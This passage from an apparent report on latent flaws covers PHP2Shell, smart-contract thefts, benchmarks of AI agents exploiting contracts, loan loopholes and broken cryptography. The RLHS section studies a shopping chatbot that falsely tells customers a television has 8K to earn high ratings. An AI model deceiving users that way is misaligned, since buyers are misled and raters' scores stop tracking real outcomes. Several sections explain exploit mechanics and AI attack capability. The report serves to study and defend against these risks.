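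Unannounced fixes and the ledger's infrequent updates may each explain some of the difference. But even the higher count is less than 2% of the suspected flaws, so there is a backlog whichever record is right.

The ledger also had about 1,654 duplicates by November, up from two in September. If other people had reported those flaws first, independent searchers are now finding many of the same ones, as Garrity predicted. But Anthropic's agents may have found some of them twice, and the total doesn't separate the two cases.

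So far, attackers have rarely used the flaws Glasswing has published. VulnCheck linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws in January 2027. This will put more pressure on developers to fix flaws quickly, but if they miss the deadline, attackers may learn about a flaw before users have a fix.

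### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, PHP's developers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. The flaws long predate AI coding tools, but the case is useful because many of its stages have known dates.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the first flaw. PHP gives each request a limited amount of memory. If a request reaches the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP can leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. Ordinary visitors would hardly ever cause this, but an attacker can do it on purpose, for example by sending a form with deeply nested field names that use up memory quickly. With the right sequence of requests, the attacker can influence the contents of the leftover memory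 and make PHP run their commands.

The main events were:

- **2012:** PHP 5.4, the earliest affected version, came out.
- **2024:** While fixing a problem from an outside security audit, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory flaw. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team could not agree on a fix, because each option might break other software or create new problems.
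- **11 August 2026:** A researcher at the security firm Calif, working in an OpenAI programme to secure open-source software, reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run commands. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the fix became the PHP security team's top priority.
- **17 October:** An attempt to exploit the flaws reached one of Amazon's decoys, according to an Amazon statement quoted by Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. Amazon does not know how the attacker had learned about them.
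- **20 October:** News of the flaws leaked. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a post on the forum Hacker News. The user later said they had not known the information was restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The PHP team moved the release forward by a day.
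- **21 October:** More attempts reached Amazon's decoys from about 02:00 UTC. The PHP team had scheduled the fix for 14:00 UTC. Mass attempts began shortly after its release, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports.
- **23–24 October:** Attackers broke into 24 firewalls, mostly on these two days, according to the security company Dream. On 24 October, decoys run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity also recorded attackers running commands.
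- **26 October:** CISA added both flaws to its catalogue and gave US federal agencies until 29 October to fix them.
- **23 November:** Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a further flaw that reopened the same route of attack.

A developer had noticed the problem two years before the AI-assisted auditing, but the fix kept stalling while the danger was theoretical. Once researchers showed that an attacker could run commands, the team finished the fix in 71 days. A working exploit can therefore shorten the time to a fix as well as the time to discovery.

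#### Leaks before the fix

Secrecy was hard to keep because many people needed the fix in advance to prepare their own updates. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes two other leaks. Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit, and people kept sharing it after the company took it down. The PHP Foundation also accuses the software company Chainguard of publishing repaired packages before the agreed time, which would have let attackers study the fix while other users were still waiting for it.

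Hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes server operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell if it had installed correctly. Some website owners didn't have to do anything, because hosting companies such as DreamHost updated their whole networks.

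Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a fix. A scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them reported versions that the PHP project no longer supports, though not all of these were necessarily vulnerable.

#### Why the damage seems to have been limited

By late October, investigators had confirmed few break-ins. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. The number may be low partly because the exploit depends on the order in which a server handles requests, which other visitors to a busy website keep disturbing. Constantin (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that Karimi's decoys used a set-up that made the attack easier, so the decoys' results do not show how often the attack would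 work elsewhere.

Attackers could get around this by choosing their targets carefully. According to Dream, the firewall attackers started with about 19,000 devices visible on the internet, narrowed them down to 240 that suited their exploit, and broke into 24. They appear to have used AI tools. On 22 of the 24, they only installed a hidden way back in. Updating PHP would not remove it, so these owners could still be harmed long after their exposure window had closed.

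The other victims were few but important. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers reached password data and login secrets at a European government body. Palo Alto Networks also reported attacks on the control pages of its own security products, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026).

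In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The small number of known break-ins supports the second view but doesn't settle the question, because the warnings led operators to update quickly and take websites offline, and nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded if they hadn't. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed.

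The case also shows how much a "time to exploitation" depends on the start and end points chosen. The first recorded attempt came four days before the fix, the first well-documented break-ins two or three days after it, and CISA's listing five days after it. All three came more than 14 years after the first vulnerable release.

### What the EU's reporting rules add

In the PHP case, much of the public evidence came from companies that chose to publish what their decoys had recorded. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has made some reporting compulsory. The Act covers most software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU, and its reporting duties also apply to products that were already on the market.

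A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

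Say a firewall maker learns of an attack at noon on 24 October and has a fix ready on 28 October. Its early warning is due by noon on 25 October, its notification by noon on 27 October, and its final report by 11 November.

These reports should give authorities earlier and more complete information about when attacks begin. They will add little information about the detection lag, because manufacturers have to report an attack only once they learn of it. A company that knows about an unexploited flaw does not have to report it under these rules. The Act also does not require authorities to publish every report, so outside researchers may still have to rely on catalogues and decoys.

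The rules also don't cover programs that a company writes with AI for its own use, because these are not products on the market. Volunteers who give away code non-commercially have no reporting duty, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties than manufacturers. Wider obligations to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates begin in December 2027.

### Did the fixes arrive in time?

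Late discovery can still prevent harm if users install a fix before attackers first exploit the flaw. For PHP, whether this happened depends on the user. A website whose host installed the fix on 21 October was protected two days before the first known break-ins. One that waited for a monthly update on 1 November was more than a week late, although attackers may never have targeted it. A server running an unsupported version will stay exposed until its owner replaces PHP or takes the server offline. If attackers had targets besides Amazon's decoy on 17 October, even the users who installed the fix first may have been too late.

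VulnCheck's figures cover exploited flaws more broadly. In 23.4% of cases, attackers had begun exploiting the flaw by the day it was published, so a fix released that day came too late to prevent the first attack. Roughly 200 of the nearly 500 exploited flaws were attacked within 31 days, so someone who installs fixes a month after publication would be too late for about two in five.

Most of the Glasswing flaws could still meet or fail the condition. In November, about 4,500 of the flaws Anthropic had reported had no known fix. Most of the suspected flaws had not reached a maintainer.

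The condition generally holds, mainly because attackers leave most flaws alone. A flaw that lasts four years does no harm if nobody exploits it. But even a small rate of exploitation adds up when an AI system writes a lot of code. In the earlier example, an agent writing 1,000 programs a day produced nearly 40 vulnerable ones daily. If attackers eventually exploited 1.3% of those flaws, that would be about one flaw from every two days' work. The real rate could be much lower for obscure programs that nobody tries to attack, or higher if AI makes it easy to attack them all.

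## What do contracts and cryptographic designs show?

Smart contracts, loan agreements and encryption methods have all failed years after experts approved them. The evidence on AI is strongest for smart contracts, where AI agents can exploit many known flaws and a simulation shows whether an attack makes money. There is much less evidence for legal contracts, because nobody can run one to see whether a loophole works. In cryptography, experts in public competitions have found serious flaws because they had years to attack a design before anyone depended on it.

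### Programs that hold money

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can send instructions to the contract, and its code is often public. Each payment leaves a dated record, so researchers can tell when an attack happened and roughly how much the attacker took.

The first famous loss came in June 2016, when an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. The fund's contract let members withdraw their money, but it sent each payment before reducing the member's recorded balance. On Ethereum, the recipient can be another program, which runs when the money arrives. The attacker's program requested another withdrawal each time it received a payment, and the contract kept paying because the balance had not yet changed. A member making an ordinary withdrawal would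 not have noticed the flaw.

The attacker took about $60 million, according to Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026). That was around 4% of the total value of Ethereum's currency, enough to threaten the whole system. On 20 July 2016, the Ethereum community reversed the theft with a hard fork, a change to the ledger's rules that takes effect only if its users adopt it. Most victims of later attacks had no realistic hope of a similar reversal.

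### Four years inside Balancer

Balancer is an application for trading cryptocurrencies held in shared pools. Four security firms had reviewed parts of its second version. On 3 November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error to take more than $100 million from it.

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, explain that before a trade, Balancer multiplied an amount by an exchange rate and rounded the result down to a whole number. At a rate of 1.058, 17 of a token's smallest units should become 17.99, but Balancer counted them as 17, a loss of about 5.5%. A single token usually contains a billion billion of these units, so the lost fraction is negligible in a normal trade.

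The attacker made the rounding error significant by first using large trades to drain a pool of almost all of one token. The error then set too low a price for a trade of 17 units. Another trade restored the balances so that the attacker could repeat the cycle. Balancer let users chain many trades and settle only at the end, so the attacker did not need to own the tokens used to drain the pool.

Reviewers had come close to finding this flaw several times. OpenZeppelin's two audits in 2021 covered pools where the rounding was harmless because the scaling step did not include an exchange rate. According to a warning in a code comment, this held only as long as nobody replaced the scaling step. In September 2021, Balancer's programmers added pools that replaced it, and a later version of the comment omitted the warning.

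Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) recounts that the firm reviewed one of the new kinds of pool in October 2021 and reported the rounding problem. The firm could not tell whether anyone could exploit the problem in that kind of pool, so it gave the finding an "undetermined severity". In September 2022, it reviewed the kind of pool that the attacker later drained, but that review did not cover Balancer's mathematical library.

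So a reviewer noticed the flaw within weeks, but the theft still happened four years later. The fix for the PHP memory flaw similarly stalled until someone produced a working attack. Trail of Bits recalls that in 2021 few people in the industry thought rounding errors were a serious threat. That changed after attackers used them to empty other applications in 2023 and 2024. An overseer could therefore keep a list of findings of unclear severity and review it whenever attackers invent a new technique.

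Estimates of the loss differ, even though the ledger is public. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* puts it at about $130 million, including losses from two applications that had copied Balancer's code, and says freezes and returns reduced this to about $96 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total at more than $125 million, with about $45 million recovered.

In a larger theft in April 2026, an attacker took $292 million from KelpDAO, another cryptocurrency application, without exploiting any flaw in the audited code. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) explains that the contract released the money as designed, because the attacker had taken over the single outside service it relied on to confirm messages from other blockchains. Runtime Verification sells the kind of formal modelling it recommends in response, but the case still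 shows that an audit of the contract alone could establish little.

### What AI agents can steal in a simulation

In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit smart contracts. They did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a research training programme. The benchmark has 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

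For each contract, the researchers copy the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment and run the copy on an isolated machine. The agent gets the contract's source code, a million units of the blockchain's own currency and one hour to write an attack that makes a profit of at least 0.1 units. The test therefore needs no human judge, and it gives each flaw a monetary value.

Ten models, each with eight attempts at each contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%), for $550 million in simulated money. This count is generous because one success in up to 80 attempts is enough. The models may also have read about the older attacks during training. On contracts that attackers had exploited only after the models' training data ended, three models together succeeded on 56%, worth up to $4.6 million. Two of the flaws accounted for 92% of that sum, so it is a poor guide to the value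 of a typical exploit.

A reviewer can find a flaw and still underestimate how much damage it can do. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.1 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same weakness, because Opus looked for every pool that had it. A reviewer who judged the severity from GPT-5's attack would have estimated less than a third of the loss that Opus caused.

The researchers also looked for flaws that nobody had reported. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed over six months and kept the 2,849 that met several conditions, including having at least $1,000 available for trading. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in total. Scanning all 2,849 contracts once with GPT-5 cost $3,476.

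One of these contracts had a function meant to estimate a user's rewards. Its programmer had left out the keyword that marks a function as read-only, so each call also gave the caller extra tokens. The other contract collected fees for a token's creator. If the creator had not named a recipient, anyone could name themselves and take the fees.

The researchers wrote to the first contract's developers and got no answer, but an anonymous volunteer rescued the money. Their agent found the second contract's flaw four days before a real attacker used it to take about $1,000, but the early discovery did not help because the researchers found no way to contact the developer.

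Newer models do better. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, 2026) reran the benchmark in May with 12 attacks reported after 1 January. Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12, again with eight attempts at each, and took $35 million in simulated money.

### Finding flaws before the theft

A defender also needs to know how many flaws an agent misses. EVMbench, a benchmark OpenAI released with the investment firm Paradigm in February 2026, tests this directly. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three kinds of task based on 117 serious vulnerabilities from 40 audits. An agent must find the flaws in a project, repair them without breaking anything, or use them to steal money on a private copy of a blockchain.

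GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 71% of the theft tasks, compared with 33% for GPT-5 six months earlier. Agents did worse at finding flaws, with the best detecting about 46%. OpenAI notes that the agents sometimes stopped after finding one problem.

OpenZeppelin (2026) raises two objections to these scores. Most of the audits were public before the models' training data ended, so the models may have remembered the answers. OpenZeppelin's staff also examined some of the newer cases and concluded that at least four "high severity" flaws could not be exploited. One depended on a subtraction wrapping round to a huge number, but the contract's programming language cancels any transaction in which that happens. OpenZeppelin sells audits, so it has a reason to find fault with an automated rival, but anyone can check technical points like this one.

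Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested AI agents on 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026. The underlying models were already finished by then, so they could not have memorized the attacks. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but when five agents tried to carry out the attacks, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The researchers concluded that AI was useful for a first check but could not replace human auditors.

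The part about exploitation was soon out of date, since Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract in its test two months later. The two tests differ, because SCONE-bench gives agents starting money and eight attempts. Still, an agent's failure to exploit a flaw is not a good reason for a company to leave it unfixed.

Neither detection score counts false alarms. In EVMbench, a reported problem that human auditors had not listed could be a mistake or a new discovery, and the graders cannot reliably tell which.

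### What Claude did and did not do at Moonwell

In February 2026, the lending application Moonwell suffered a loss that many people blamed on AI-written code. The public record doesn't show that AI wrote the faulty part.

Moonwell's users borrow money against cryptocurrency they put up as security. One accepted token, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 ether, Ethereum's currency, or roughly $2,200. To value cbETH in dollars, the software had to multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether. A change that took effect on 15 February left out this step, so Moonwell valued each token at $1.12.

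Automated traders noticed at once. If a borrower's collateral falls too low in value, Moonwell lets anyone repay the debt and take the collateral, so the traders could repay about a dollar and receive a token worth $2,200. They took 1,096 of these tokens. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in debts that nobody would repay. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) puts the net loss to 181 borrowers at about $2.68 million.

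A human contributor submitted the change, which included work credited jointly to Claude Opus 4.6. Rekt's anonymous article *Moonwell* lists Claude's contributions as some tidying, better handling of repeated set-up steps, and a check that prices were above zero. The wrong price, $1.12, passed that check. The article says in one place that Claude failed to notice the missing multiplication and in another that "the AI made the error", but it doesn't show who wrote the faulty setting. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the auditor who first blamed Claude later softened this, saying a senior developer could have made the same mistake.

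There is better evidence about the reviewers. GitHub Copilot, another AI tool, reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers approved the change, and Moonwell's members approved it with 99.1% of the votes cast. None of them caught the error, though an ordinary test comparing the reported price with the market price would have.

Moonwell is a poor example of a latent defect, because the price was wrong for everyone from the first minute. In most software, an error like this would have embarrassed the company until someone corrected it, but here traders were already watching for mistakes they could profit from. Moonwell's risk managers limited new borrowing after four minutes, but correcting the price took a vote and a compulsory waiting period of five days. The waiting period is there to protect users against hasty or malicious changes.

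### Why attackers leave most flagged contracts alone

Despite some large thefts, attackers seem to have exploited few of the smart contracts reported as vulnerable. *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (Perez and Livshits, 2019) examined 23,327 contracts that six academic projects had reported as vulnerable, searching more than 20 million transactions for signs of an attack. Attackers may have exploited 463 of the contracts, or just under 2%. The sum involved was at most 0.27% of the money the contracts held.

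Part of the explanation is that "vulnerable" here means only that a tool raised a warning. The tools also often disagreed: two of them analysed 774 contracts that at least one flagged for the DAO's weakness, but both flagged only 24%. *Why smart contracts reported as vulnerable were not exploited* examined 4,364 contracts flagged by a different set of tools and found 75% of them unexploitable. If the same share of the earlier contracts were unexploitable, attackers would have exploited about 8% of the rest. Even contracts that experts chose as examples of vulnerable code can turn out to be safe. In *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025), researchers managed to exploit only 91 of 143.

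The other part is how the money was distributed. Perez and Livshits found that a few contracts held most of the funds, and that the warnings about those contracts were false or described flaws nobody could exploit in practice. The contracts with real flaws mostly held too little to be worth an attacker's time.

AI reduces the protection a contract gets from holding little money. In the scan of 2,849 contracts, running GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract and would have earned about $1.30, a profit of about eight cents. Xiao and colleagues estimate that better models increased the number of successful attacks possible on the same computing budget about 3.4 times in six months. Another improvement of that size would cut the cost of the scan to about 36 cents per contract, and an attacker could then profit from contracts holding less than a third as much money. The 2% figure dates from a time when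 a person had to decide whether a contract was worth examining.

### Why a legal text cannot settle every case

People, rather than computers, carry out a legal contract, and they have to decide what its words mean, often years after signing and in circumstances nobody discussed.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difficulty with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but less clearly a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. A drafter who listed all of these would still miss whatever somebody invents next. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every possible situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee everything, and covering the unlikely events they can foresee would mean paying lawyers to argue about them.

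Adding detail to a contract can create new loopholes. A long loan agreement contains general prohibitions, exceptions to them, and definitions that control how both apply. Someone who wants a particular result can work backwards from it, looking for a chain of exceptions that allows it. Each exception may be reasonable, and the lawyers who checked them one at a time may never have considered the chain. The rounding flaw in Balancer and the Spectre flaw in processors also came from combining parts that had each seemed safe.

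### The J.Crew trap door

J.Crew, an American clothing retailer, owed its lenders about $1.5 billion. If it failed to repay them, they could claim most of its property, including its brand name. J.Crew's parent company separately owed about $500 million on notes due in 2019 and was unlikely to repay them.

The loan agreement sorted the companies in the J.Crew group into three kinds:

- **Guarantors** had promised to repay the loan and had pledged their property to the lenders.
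- **Restricted subsidiaries** that were not guarantors had pledged nothing but still had to obey the agreement's limits.
- **Unrestricted subsidiaries** were outside those limits and could borrow against whatever they owned.

The lenders' protection depended on limiting how much could move from the first group to the third. One exception let guarantors invest up to $150 million in restricted subsidiaries that had not pledged their property, and another allowed $100 million of investments for general purposes. A third exception, later called the trap door, had no dollar limit of its own. It let those restricted subsidiaries pass on to an unrestricted subsidiary whatever they had received through permitted investments.

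In December 2016, J.Crew combined the exceptions. It valued a 72% share of its domestic trademarks at $250 million, the sum of the first two allowances. It transferred the share to a restricted subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, which used the trap door to pass it to an unrestricted one. The $150 million allowance was meant to keep property under the agreement's limits, but the trap door let it leave. In 2017, the group used the trademarks to back new notes, which it offered to holders of the parent company's old notes.

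J.Crew asked a New York court to declare the transfer valid. Before the court ruled, lenders who held most of the debt accepted a settlement, although a few refused and sued. The version of the agreement with the trap door dated from March 2014, less than three years before J.Crew used the trap door. In that time, nothing had gone wrong with the loan that could have alerted the lenders.

Lenders responded with a clause called the J.Crew blocker, which typically forbids a borrower from moving important trademarks and patents to unrestricted subsidiaries. Some also removed the trap door. The new wording protected only new loans and existing loans that the borrower agreed to amend, and a borrower in trouble has little reason to give up a useful loophole.

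The fix also left gaps, because a blocker that covers only unrestricted subsidiaries does not prevent transfers to restricted subsidiaries that have not guaranteed the loans. In 2024, the software company Pluralsight moved intellectual property to such a subsidiary, which then borrowed from Pluralsight's owner. Software developers make the same mistake when they block the attack they have seen but leave another route to the same flaw.

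It can also take years to find out whether a loophole works. In 2020, the mattress maker Serta Simmons and a majority of its lenders agreed to exchange old debt for new debt that ranked ahead of the other lenders' claims. They relied on an exception for an "open market purchase". A bankruptcy judge agreed in 2023 that the exception applied, but a federal appeals court rejected that reading on December 31, 2024. A reviewer in 2020 could have flagged the phrase as risky, but had no way to test how the courts would rule.

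### AI as drafter and loophole finder

Researchers have little data on how often AI-drafted contracts contain loopholes. They have mostly tested whether AI helps lawyers finish work that looks good when it is delivered.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, describes a randomized experiment in which law students completed four tasks, including drafting a contract, with or without GPT-4. Under blind grading, the AI improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, though it made the students much faster. But nobody played a hostile party with a reason to misread the contracts, so the grades don't measure how well they would hold up in a dispute.

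Tests of contract review have a similar limit. CUAD (2021) tests whether a model can find 41 kinds of clause, such as a limit on liability, in 510 contracts annotated by legal experts. *Better Call GPT* (2024) compared language models with junior lawyers at spotting problems in procurement contracts, using senior lawyers' judgments as the standard. It found that the best models did about as well as the junior lawyers at a tiny fraction of the cost. A model can therefore score well by finding the issues that experienced lawyers already look for, but could still miss a flaw like the J.Crew trap door, which experienced lawyers on the other side of the deal missed.

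These models are old, and current ones would probably score higher. A better test would give an AI system a contract and a goal, such as moving the trademarks out of the lenders' reach, and have independent lawyers judge its plan. The test could use old agreements if the model had not read about the disputes over them. The lawyers might still disagree about which plans courts would uphold.

Hemberg and colleagues tried this kind of search on tax law in *Detecting Tax Evasion* (2016), where the adversary is a taxpayer trying to owe less. They used a computer model of partnerships and a small part of the US tax code. One set of programs searched for sequences of transactions that reduced tax, while another adjusted the rules for choosing whom to audit, and each set improved in response to the other. The search could reproduce a known tax shelter, but only because people had first turned the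 relevant rules into code.

Language models can work from the legal text. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme asked models to check known tax strategies, fill in missing steps and devise complete strategies of their own. They report that one of the resulting strategies was entirely new. This shows that such a search can succeed, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would, or how many plausible but useless strategies a tax authority's staff would have to read for each real one.

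Besides closing particular loopholes, lawmakers can write a broad rule against abuse, a defence that programmers mostly lack. US law, for example, lets courts disregard some transactions that make no real difference to a taxpayer's position apart from reducing tax. Such a rule can stop a scheme that nobody foresaw, but honest taxpayers can't always tell in advance what it forbids. Commercial lenders and borrowers often prefer exact wording because they want to know their rights and obligations, but this leaves more room for a party who reads the contract closely to exploit loopholes.

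### Years of expert attack

Cryptographers publish a design and invite everyone to break it before anyone relies on it, which is the opposite of a private contract review.

In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for new encryption and signature methods that could withstand quantum computers. It accepted 69 submissions for the first round in 2017. Researchers had good reason to attack them, because breaking a well-known design builds a cryptographer's reputation. Two of the designs went unbroken for years until researchers broke them in 2022.

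Rainbow was a digital signature scheme from 2005. Its public key was a large set of equations that were hard to solve directly but easy for the owner, who knew their hidden structure. NIST named Rainbow one of three signature finalists in 2020. In February 2022, Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, which showed how to recover the hidden structure by solving a much smaller set of equations. The attack took an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop against the lowest security level of the second-round version. Larger keys would have slowed the attack but made Rainbow less practical, and NIST did not select it.

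SIKE advanced even further in the process. It was based on a 2011 design and let two parties agree on a secret key. In simplified terms, each side takes a secret walk through a huge network of mathematical objects called elliptic curves and publishes where the walk ended. Each also publishes how its walk moved certain points, which the other side needs to finish the calculation. Cryptographers knew that this extra information might help an attacker, but for years nobody could use it against SIKE itself.

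On 5 July 2022, NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had an attack that used a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 to test guesses about the secret walk one small piece at a time. If a walk had 100 steps with two choices at each, checking each step separately would take at most 200 tests, compared with up to about 10^30 if an attacker could test only complete walks. Their program recovered a key for the smallest official version in about an hour on a single processor core.

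SIKE had a mathematical security proof, and the attack did not show any mistake in it. Such proofs show that breaking the method is at least as hard as solving some underlying problem, but in SIKE's case that problem turned out to be easy.

The attack also shows how a flaw can become usable without any change to the design. The theorem was 25 years old and publicly available, but someone who knew it had to notice that it applied. Repeated tests by people with the same background might never have revealed the connection, and nobody could have predicted the attack from how long SIKE had survived.

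NIST had not yet standardized either design, so few systems had to change. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE in web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an established method so that an attacker would have to break both. Without that precaution, anyone who had recorded the traffic could have decrypted it once SIKE was broken in 2022, and later software updates could not have protected it.

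NIST published its first three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024, nearly eight years after its call for proposals. The wait left traffic exposed, because spies can record it now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. NIST chose methods that depend on different mathematical problems, so that one discovery would be less likely to break them all.

### Three kinds of flaw compared

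| | Smart contracts | Legal contracts | Cryptographic designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Anyone online, including automated traders | Usually the other party and its advisers | Researchers, criminals and intelligence agencies |
| What proves a flaw | An attack that makes money in a simulation | A court ruling, or a settlement that avoids one | A program that recovers keys or forges signatures, or a mathematical argument |
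| Time from design or release to attack | About four years for Balancer, seconds for Moonwell | Under three years for J.Crew | About 17 years for Rainbow, 11 for the design behind SIKE |
| Repair after release | Possible if someone can pause or change the contract, but stolen money may be gone | Usually needs the other party's consent | Users can switch methods, but recorded messages stay exposed |

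The times come from a few famous cases and are not averages. The Balancer figure starts when the flawed code was written, while the J.Crew figure starts when the agreement took effect.

The second row matters most for an overseer of AI work. Before a smart contract is released, an AI attacker can try to steal its funds on a copy of the blockchain, and researchers can often try a cryptographic attack on a smaller version of the design. There is no comparable way to test for a legal loophole.

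Where repair is difficult, the overseer can limit the damage in advance. Trail of Bits recommends capping how fast money can leave a smart contract and including a way to pause the contract in an emergency. Google and Cloudflare used a second layer of encryption to limit the damage if SIKE was broken. A lender could likewise cap the total value of property that may leave its reach, whichever exceptions the borrower uses. With a cap of $100 million, J.Crew could still have found the trap door, but it could not have moved $250 million of trademarks through it.

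## Can training make use of harm that appears late?

Training can use evidence of harm that appears late, mainly when developers turn an old flaw into a new task with a test that detects it. Models trained on such tests produce fewer flaws of the kinds the tests cover. There is little evidence that this training protects against an attacker who tries a different kind of attack, and experiments with the Go-playing program KataGo suggest that it often doesn't.

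### What happens before the first correction

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs a day and 2% of them contain a latent defect, which makes 20 flawed programs a day. If people take 90 days to discover such a flaw, then by the time they find the first one the system has shipped

1,000 × 2% × 90 = 1,800

flawed programs.

On the first day, a rater tries one of these programs, sees that it works and gives it a high score. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to write similar programs. This repeats every day for three months. When harm is finally reported, it involves a program that an older version of the model wrote. Lowering that program's score now achieves little, because the current model may never write that exact program again, even if it still makes the same mistake in others. Developers need a fresh task in which the current model can make the mistake, and a test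 that detects it. Each week they spend building these and retraining the model adds another 140 flawed programs.

The first discovery may also help developers find only a few of the 1,800 programs. They can search for all the rest at once if every program shares the same flaw. But if the flaws fall evenly into 40 types, the developers can find only 45 programs this way, and the other 1,755 stay in use until somebody finds the other 39 types.

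Slow correction is acceptable in Christiano's low-stakes setting, where little can go wrong before a flaw is corrected. When stakes are higher, developers need some evidence of an output's flaws by the time it is delivered. Researchers have tried to get this evidence by simulating the output's consequences, attacking the output before scoring it, and training against an opponent that keeps changing its attack.

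### Rating an answer after seeing a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the table of every product's features. If the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K, the customer leaves happy, gives a good rating and is disappointed only later.

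The researchers define the customer's utility as the sum of the rewards that follow the conversation, with later rewards discounted:

U = sum over t of γ^t × r_t,

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. They then distinguish two estimates of U. The foresight value is the utility the customer expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts, and that model need not have seen the conversation.

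Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot's false claim makes the customer 95% sure of getting 8K, it raises the foresight value to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The hindsight value is −1 because the world model uses the product table, so the chatbot can't raise it by lying.

RLHS therefore simulates what the customer buys and how it turns out, and collects the rating only afterwards. In the main experiments, a large language model simulated both the customer and the world. A purchase's true score was −1 if it lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was higher the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable option, up to a maximum of 1. Buying nothing scored 0. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true score was −0.71. Training with simulated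 outcomes lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the true score to 0.18.

A study with 200 people gave a similar result. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both kinds of chatbot (3.69 out of 5 with simulated outcomes, 3.74 without), but the true score was 0.43 with simulated outcomes and −0.16 without. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 23% with them and 64% without.

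Even a weak simulator helped, as the true score was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading people.

Rating outputs after simulating their consequences removes a reason to deceive, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge. The simulator could draw on a table for the truth about the television, but no such table exists for undiscovered attacks. If it simulates only ordinary users of the ZIP unpacker, the unsafe version will get through the simulated year without trouble and receive the same rating as the safe one. Developers could tell the simulator to assume that a break-in happened and work out how, but it would then have to find the flaws as a red-teamer does, and it could miss the same ones. In 2021, for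 example, a simulator would have had to invent the attack on SIKE to include it.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. In the RLHS theory, stopping after N steps can change the estimated difference between two chatbots by at most

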